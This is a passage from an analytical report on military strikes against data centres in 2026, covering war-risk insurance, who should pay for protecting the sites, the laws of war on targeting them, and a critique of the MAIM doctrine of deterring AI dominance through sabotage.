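| War cover for Gulf property, as a share of its value | Well under 1% | 6–8% | An analyst at S&P Global Ratings |
| Most cover available for one data centre | Up to $3 billion | About $100 million | Aon, a broker |

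Aon's figures come from Money.bg's *Военните застраховки в Близкия Изток поскъпнаха с 1900%*, which repeats Semafor's reporting. Aon earns money by arranging insurance, so it benefits when companies worry about being uninsured. S&P rates insurers and has less to gain from alarm, but its analyst describes a similar rise. Prices may have fallen since then, though *War-risk insurance braces for prolonged elevated premiums as Hormuz ceasefire buckles* (Recamara, 2026) reports that prices for ships in the Strait of Hormuz were still near record highs in late June.

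For an AI data centre, the limit on insurance cover matters more than the price. A $100 million policy would cover about 0.3% of a $30 billion site, and even the old $3 billion limit would have covered only 10%.

Premiums can also be used to estimate the chance of an attack. If any successful attack would use up the whole $100 million, and insurers broke even on a $5 million premium, the chance of a successful attack would be 5 per cent a year. But insurers also need to cover their costs and be paid for taking the risk. If that takes up half the premium, the chance is 2.5 per cent. If four in five attempts succeed, the chance of an attempt is about 3 per cent a year. At that rate, the $50 million measure in the earlier example pays for itself if the loss is $6 billion but not if it is $1.5 billion.

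This is a rough average across hotels, energy plants and data centres. The risk to Stargate UAE, which Iran has publicly threatened, is surely higher.

Insurance could encourage protection if safer sites paid lower premiums. Suppose a measure lowers an attack's chance of success from 0.8 to 0.3, and the premium falls in proportion. An owner with $3 billion of cover at 5 per cent would save about $94 million a year, nearly twice the $50 million cost of the measure. An owner with only $100 million of cover would save about $3 million a year, so the collapse in the cover limit removed most of the incentive.

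Insurers and owners may disagree about whether a secret attack counts as war. In 2017, malicious software that Western governments attributed to Russia struck the drug company Merck, whose insurers refused to pay, citing war exclusions. A New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck in 2023. Since then, the insurance market Lloyd's of London has required clearer exclusions for state-backed cyber attacks. In the Gulf, a legal dispute over who pays for damaged energy plants had already begun in March, according to Hart Energy (2026).

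Governments can take on risks that insurers won't. Britain has backed terrorism insurance since 1993 and the United States since 2002, but neither designed its scheme for war. Recamara reports that large insurers are backing a $40 billion American reinsurance facility (insurance for insurers) for the Hormuz crisis. A similar fund for data centres would have to be much larger, since a single 1-gigawatt site costs about $38 billion.

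### Why an owner may spend too little

Owners of many data centres spend 5 per cent or less of the construction budget on physical protection, and sometimes less than 1 per cent, according to Dunton (2025), writing for the Security Industry Association. The association represents companies that sell such protection. A small share doesn't prove that owners spend too little, because a remote site in a peaceful country may need little more than a fence.

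A better reason to expect underspending is that customers and the public bear part of the loss. All the other critical sectors rely on the big cloud sites. Dave Wulf, a security specialist quoted by Bloomberg Government, says the same of AI data centres, which is an exaggeration for now.

Suppose that an attack costs the owner $1.5 billion, its customers $1 billion and the wider public $500 million, and that the chance of an attempt is 5 per cent a year. The $50 million measure, which prevents half of attempts from succeeding, saves $75 million a year in total. But it saves the owner only $37.5 million, so the owner won't buy it unless customers or the state contribute the remaining $12.5 million.

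The owner will spend still less if it expects the government to compensate it. If it expects compensation for half its loss, the measure saves it less than $19 million a year, and the contribution needed rises to more than $31 million. The government can reduce this problem by announcing before an attack what it will and won't pay for. That promise may be hard to keep once a bank or hospital has lost its data, so it is more convincing if the government has also required backups.

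If the air force already protects a city well, a data centre there benefits less from its own walls, so it makes sense for the owner to build fewer of them. Relying on the state for air defence becomes wasteful when an owner leaves out protection because it expects help that the air force never planned to give.

### Owner, customer or taxpayer?

The case for making owners pay is strongest for fire walls, backups, spare parts and the choice of site. Owners control these things and profit from the data centre, and paying for the risk gives them a reason to build somewhere safer. The Ukrainian hosting company MiroHost had reserved capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia. When Russia destroyed its Kyiv data centre, only about one customer in 20 suffered, according to Interfax-Ukraine. A small company managed this during a war, so large cloud companies shouldn't need taxpayers to pay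 for their backups.

Even if owners pay for protection, customers will bear part of the cost, because owners can raise prices. Antoniuk reports that Nikita Tsaplin, who runs the Russian hosting company RUVDS, expects stronger protection to affect what users pay. If a 1-gigawatt site earned $10 billion a year, passing on $50 million in protection costs would add only 0.5 per cent to its prices.

This is partly fair, since a bank that needs service at all hours can pay for spare capacity abroad while a student project does without. Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026) reports that investors and analysts expected businesses to store data in more places after the March strikes. Cloud companies can charge for each extra copy, so they earn some revenue from their customers' caution.

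The weakness of relying on customers is that they can't easily judge what they are buying. They may want assurances that a strike won't interrupt their service again, but no provider in the Gulf can reasonably promise that, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. A provider could at least publish where it keeps backups and how quickly it has restored service in tests.

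The case for taxpayers paying is strongest for air defence. An enemy may bomb a data centre to hurt the country rather than the company, and the company didn't choose the war. In many countries the company can't lawfully run its own air defence, and a radar that protects one building can also warn its neighbours. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* (2025) calls the failure to treat data centres as national defence assets a "strategic blind spot". This goes too far as a general rule, because most data centres do nothing for national defence and losing some of them would do little harm.

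One objection to public air defence for a private AI site is that it subsidises some of the world's richest companies. If the state provides a crew that costs $20 million a year, the owner's shareholders gain from a service they didn't buy. Public protection may also encourage companies to build in dangerous places.

Charging the company would answer much of this objection. American air passengers pay a security fee of $5.60 for each one-way trip, and an AI company could likewise pay for a crew that mainly protects its site, with taxpayers covering the benefit to everyone else. The charge should come with a public decision about which sites to protect first. Otherwise the crews would go to the companies that could pay most, whether or not the country depended on their sites. Owner and taxpayer are harder to separate in the UAE, where an Abu Dhabi state fund owns shares in G42.

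Money alone would not solve the shortage of interceptors. The American defence department has requested $20.6 billion to defend its bases and other assets against drones in fiscal year 2027, according to Wakefield and colleagues, though most of its new drone spending depends on a separate law. Crews for 20 AI sites, at $20 million a site, would cost $400 million a year, about 2 per cent of that request. But the Patriot missiles those crews might need can take years to replace.

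An owner who paid the $3.9 million price of a Patriot missile would therefore pay less than its real cost. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the army will need the missile elsewhere before a replacement arrives, and that the missile would then have an 80 per cent chance of preventing $100 million of damage. Using it at the data centre costs the country an expected $40 million in lost protection, about ten times the price. A cheaper defence at the site would avoid that loss.

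Governments therefore have good reason to keep Patriots for threats that only Patriots can stop, and to let AI companies pay for cheap interceptors that trained public crews operate. Those crews are scarce too, so a government should send them first to sites whose loss would endanger the public, such as a cloud region that hospitals rely on. A site that only trains models can usually wait longer, unless the models serve national defence.

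## Do deterrence and the laws of war protect data centres?

No country has enough interceptors and crews to guard every data centre, so the safety of most sites depends partly on enemies choosing not to attack. The law of armed conflict forbids attacks on civilian data centres, but a site can lose this protection if an army uses it, and the public usually can't find out whether one does. Some strategists hope that the threat of sabotage by rivals will also deter states from racing for AI dominance. The strikes of 2026 showed that cheap weapons can easily damage data centres, but they are poor evidence that this vulnerability makes states more careful.

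### When an army may attack a data centre

Under the law of armed conflict, every object is either civilian or a military objective, and an army may attack only military objectives. According to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a data centre is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage at the time. Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined the 1977 treaty that contains this definition, but the definition binds them as customary law.

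A data centre normally meets the first condition if an army uses it to process intelligence, plan operations or run military AI. The army must be using that particular site, or be almost certain to use it later, so a military contract with the owner isn't enough. The advantage in the second condition must be real, not speculative. A site that trained a military model before the war and now does only civilian work doesn't qualify, presumably because destroying it wouldn't deprive the army of the model. Under the prevailing view, an attacker that is in doubt must treat the site as civilian.

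Even an attack on a military objective must be proportionate, meaning the expected civilian harm must not be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The attacker must also take feasible precautions to reduce that harm. If a cyber operation would cut off the army's data as effectively as a bomb, the attacker should use the cyber operation.

### An army and a bank in one building

An army might run targeting software on a few racks in a data centre that also stores a bank's account records. If the army's racks meet both conditions, the whole building becomes a military objective, because a bomb can't reliably destroy some racks and spare the rest.

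Lawyers disagree about whether an attacker must then weigh damage to the bank's servers. The United States and Israel hold that it doesn't have to, because the servers are part of the target, while the International Committee of the Red Cross holds that it does. Lawyers also disagree about whether data is an "object" in the legal sense, and therefore whether the loss of the bank's records counts as damage.

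According to Just Security, an attacker can ignore the bank's customers losing access to their accounts unless this leads to physical harm, such as severe hunger. If a hospital used the same building, harm to its patients would count, but only if the attacker could foresee it. Cloud companies rarely disclose what a particular building hosts.

| Use of the site | Is it a military objective? | Civilian harm the attacker must weigh |
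|---|---|---|
| Bank only; the cloud company has military contracts elsewhere | No | None to weigh: an attack is unlawful |
| Army and bank together | Yes, if destroying it gives a definite advantage | People inside and nearby, other buildings; in the Red Cross view, also the bank's servers |
| Army and hospital together | Yes, on the same condition | The same, plus foreseeable harm to patients |
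| Trained a military model before the war, now civilian | No | None to weigh: an attack is unlawful |
| Unfinished, but an army is almost certain to use it | Possibly | Builders on the site, people and buildings nearby |

Backups affect whether the civilian harm from an attack is excessive. If the army keeps copies of its data elsewhere, destroying one site gains the attacker little, so the same civilian harm is more likely to be excessive. If the bank keeps copies elsewhere, the attack does less civilian harm and is easier to justify. UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, says instead that the attacker's advantage must be assessed without regard to the army's copies.

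In *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, Moffet and Travers (2026) read the law more strictly. They argue that bombing a mostly civilian data centre to reach a few military servers may be indiscriminate, and that the harm would be hard to justify if the site also runs software for water, transport or electricity. Their argument seems right for a site with many essential tenants, but less convincing for a building that mainly serves an army and has one bank as a tenant.

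Governments also have a duty to keep military and civilian computing apart where feasible. South Korea has a separate data centre for its armed forces, and when North Korea attacked it in 2017, civilian data and services were unaffected. Israel argues that its own data centres can't match what the big cloud companies offer. But separation need not be very expensive. At Epoch AI's rate, a separate 20-megawatt site for an army would cost about $760 million, most of it for servers the army would need anyway. Moving military computing there would remove a reason to attack a campus worth $38 billion.

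Being far from a war may not protect a data centre if its customers include an army fighting in that war. UNIDIR warns that armies can use data centres in neutral countries, which gives their enemies a reason to strike there.

### Iran's reasons and threats

Iranian state television said the March strikes were meant to "identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. Taken literally, this reason would make the attack unlawful, because an army has to establish what a site does before striking it. According to Just Security, Iran more likely struck because the United States or its partners might have been using the sites.

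That suspicion had some basis, since the American military is a large customer of AWS. But American rules require cloud contractors to store defence data inside the United States or on the defence department's own premises, unless an official approves an exception. Running military AI in the Gulf is more plausible than storing secrets there, because a nearby site responds faster. No public evidence shows that any army was using the sites that Iran damaged.

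Experts disagree about whether the strikes were lawful. Vincent Boulanin, who studies military AI, thought the sites were very likely purely civilian and the attack therefore unlawful, according to Euronews' *Data centres are the new target in modern warfare during Iran war* (2026). Moffet and Travers call the strikes likely war crimes. According to Just Security, the public facts don't allow a definitive verdict. On those facts the strikes look unlawful, because Iran needed good grounds for thinking that the sites were military and has published none, though it might have secret intelligence that would change this conclusion.

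The same uncertainty applies to the American and Israeli bombing of at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March. SMEX mentions reports that one had links to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), which would make that strike easier to justify.

Iran's later statements relied more on revenge. On 2 April the IRGC claimed to have destroyed Amazon's cloud centre in Bahrain in retaliation for "assassinations" of Iranians, according to Xinhua's *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain* (2026). In July it claimed to have destroyed Amazon's central infrastructure there with several cruise missiles, according to Euronews' *Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). The stated reason was an American strike on an unfinished nuclear power plant, as w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026) reported. Retaliation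 is not part of either condition for a military objective. Another IRGC statement, reported in NDTV's *Iran claims it attacked Amazon data centre in Bahrain*, did give a military reason, saying that the site supplied information to the American army.

Amazon had several buildings in Bahrain, so more than one of these claims could be true. But the force making them has repeatedly announced that it destroyed the company's hub, so it is not a reliable source on the damage.

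Iran threatened Stargate UAE on 3 April, days after the IRGC had listed 18 American technology companies as legitimate targets. Iran said it would destroy energy and communications infrastructure belonging to Israel and to regional companies with American shareholders if the United States carried out its threats against Iran's power plants, according to eWeek's *Iran Threatens 'Annihilation' of OpenAI's $30B Stargate Data Center in Abu Dhabi*. The video carrying the threat showed a satellite image of the building site.

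Having American shareholders doesn't make a data centre a military objective, and an unfinished one could qualify only if there were firm plans for military use. But Iran threatened Stargate UAE to protect its own power plants, and such a threat can be useful whether or not carrying it out would be lawful. Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026) still treated the threat as serious after the ceasefire that April. No strike on Stargate UAE has been reported since. According to the IRGC, the United States hit the unfinished nuclear plant in July, and the IRGC retaliated in Bahrain instead. The threat to Stargate may have been a bluff, or Iran may just have preferred an easier target.

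### The argument for mutual sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, argues that states will deter each other from seeking AI dominance because each can sabotage the others' projects. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the cold war.

The argument is that a state with sole control of a superintelligence, an AI that surpasses people in nearly every field, might quickly develop weapons that nobody else could counter. Losing control of the AI would also endanger other countries. Rivals could not rely on the state's promises, so they would threaten to disable the project before it succeeded. The clearest trigger would be what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without people and each generation builds the next.

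For the threat to keep the peace, three further premises have to hold:

1. Sabotage is cheap compared with the project. Leading AI needs huge, hot buildings that are hard to bury, and it depends on a fragile supply of chips. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that security at most AI companies is lax.
2. Rivals can see enough of each other's work to know when to act.
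3. Retaliation stays limited. States would start with covert sabotage, move on to open cyber attacks and bomb buildings only as a last resort, and each side would know these steps in advance.

A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state acts first, to stop something it fears. The threat can therefore work even if the victim never learns who attacked. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that this reverses the logic of the cold war. In his view, peace lasted because neither side could disarm the other with a first strike, and MAIM would make first strikes official policy.

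### Would sabotage stop a determined state?

Mazarr, of RAND, doubts the first premise. He says neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. An attacker might not need to hit hundreds, because there are few very large sites. But newer training methods may let a project continue after losing one.

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, also argue that the threat of sabotage may not deter. A state loses its project whether it gives up or is sabotaged, so it might as well try. Suppose it spends $38 billion on a site and sabotage stops the project nine times out of ten. Trying is still worthwhile if success is worth more than $380 billion. If sabotage works 99 times out of 100, that threshold rises to $3.8 trillion, which is still small beside the value of dominating the world. Deterrence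 would therefore require sabotage that is almost certain to work, or the fear of something worse, such as war.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping every project. A state that expects sabotage has to spend money on protection instead of research, and it may choose slower and safer methods if rivals threaten to sabotage only projects that use the most dangerous ones. This defence is reasonable, but slowing the race is a more modest aim than MAIM's name suggests.

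### Can rivals see enough?

Jason Ross Arnold disputes the second premise in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Spies can count chips and data centres, but these may be poor measures of progress, because a better algorithm can matter as much. His example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model needed far less computing than leading American models and surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Arnold adds that a breakthrough may come too fast for anyone to respond and that work spread over many laboratories is hard to follow. Spying can also raise tensions, since a state that watches a rival's project can steal from it.

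A state that misses a real breakthrough loses to its rival, while one that mistakes a commercial cloud project for a bid for dominance may start a needless war. Such false alarms could easily outnumber true ones. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance in any year that a rival is close to dominance, and an intelligence service recognises nine in ten such cases but wrongly raises the alarm in 5 per cent of the other years. It then gives a true alarm in 1.8 per cent of all years and a false one in 4.9 per cent, so nearly three in four alarms are false.

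Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most forecasts an intelligence recursion takes months or years to produce a superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They also deny that deterrence needs exact red lines. The United States has never said precisely which cyber attack on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid. For clearer warning, they want states to agree on data centre inspections and on ways to verify where chips are. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also points out that states can get better at monitoring rivals' projects and at sabotaging them.

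The comparison with the power grid is weaker than it looks, because everyone would notice a national blackout, while an intelligence recursion would begin inside a building that looks no different from outside. Inspections would help much more than vagueness, but they need the consent of the inspected state. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that fears human extinction from AI, agrees that states won't stay passive while a rival races ahead. It still judges MAIM unlikely to be stable in its present form, partly because nobody can monitor the red lines.

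### Escalation and the temptation to strike early

If each side expects to be attacked as it gets close to superintelligence, each has a reason to attack first. Arnold describes a spiral in which each side knows this and knows that the other knows it. Mazarr and his colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the danger is real but say it comes from the race, not from MAIM. They argue that without agreed steps, frightened states would still attack, and with less warning. They add that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might even prefer war if it saw no other way to stop a rival. They are right that abandoning the doctrine wouldn't remove the fear. But announcing that visible projects may be sabotaged also gives states a reason to hide them, which would make the second premise less likely to hold.

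If AI projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, missiles would be the only threat left. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls this situation dangerously unstable. A state that wanted to stop a project would have to choose between doing nothing and bombing a nuclear power.

Such an attack in peacetime would also need a legal basis for using force at all, before any question of whether the data centre is a military objective. The UN Charter generally permits force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval, and a training run is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for dominance could be considered an act of war, and that norms will change as governments grasp the danger. The change in norms is a forecast, and a state that acted on it today would struggle to convince its allies.

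### What 2026 adds

The strikes partly support the first premise. Weapons that cost tens of thousands of dollars shut down parts of AWS for months, and Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, hit Yandex, the leading AI company in Russia, which has thousands. Even a temporary shutdown might matter in a race where the largest sites grow so quickly. But Yandex says its supercomputers survived, and all these sites were small and within range of an enemy already at war. The strikes are therefore weak evidence about whether China could stop a project in Texas.

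The year's events give Arnold some support on the second premise. Satellites can easily find a large data centre, but lawyers and researchers who examined the AWS strikes could not establish whether any army had been using the buildings. Intelligence services know more than the public, but Iran's explanation implies that Iran wasn't sure either.

Retaliation did not end the attacks. Russia was still claiming strikes on Ukrainian data centres in December, two months after Ukraine hit Yandex, and Iran claimed new attacks on Amazon after the bombing in Tehran. None of these strikes visibly turned a limited war into a much larger one, either. Both facts are weak evidence about MAIM, because one more damaged building changes little in a war with daily bombing, whereas in peacetime the first missile would start the war.

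The attackers also had different aims. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* explains the Gulf attacks as an attempt to restore Iran's deterrence by hurting America's partners and using up their air defences. Nobody has suggested that AWS in Bahrain or Yandex was close to AI dominance.

### Restraint or invitation?

A threat restrains people only if they can avoid the harm by changing what they do. Under MAIM, a state can avoid sabotage by giving up its bid for dominance. The owners of Stargate UAE had no such choice in April, because Iran's threat depended on whether the United States attacked Iranian power plants. Halting all their AI work would not have made the site any safer.

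*AI Sovereignty* describes another way vulnerability can invite attack. In its model, rival states try to weaken each other's electricity, water and data centres as part of ordinary competition, even when none is close to dominance. The model is qualitative and its assumptions are open to dispute, but Iran's strikes fit it better than MAIM.

The case for leaving sites exposed is stronger between the United States and China. If one of them could suddenly leap ahead, large, visible data centres would give the other some assurance that it could still intervene, and a reason to negotiate before it panicked. Mazarr expects progress to be gradual and uneven, with no single winning moment. In that case, a pre-emptive strike would gain nothing, and exposed data centres would only make a disastrous mistake more likely. He proposes that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects,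 and that the United States disperse, conceal and harden its own. His RAND colleagues Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour making the AI industry more resilient over slowing progress.

Hendrycks and Khoja would treat heavy protection against sabotage as a sign of hostile intent. The wars of 2026 have made that sign much harder to interpret, because planners in the UAE and Russia now have an ordinary defensive reason to put data centres underground. A rival looking at satellite images can't tell whether the owner fears Shahed drones or wants to race in secret to develop AI.

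Some protection is compatible with both views. A fire wall, a spare transformer or concrete that stops a 40-kilogram warhead would help a Gulf operator against Iran, but would hardly prevent a great power with heavy missiles from disabling the site. But burying data centres deep underground or spreading them over many sites would make sabotage harder for a great power too. A government that did this for fear of drones could reduce its rivals' suspicion by letting inspectors in, though that would give those rivals a closer look at what it is trying to protect.
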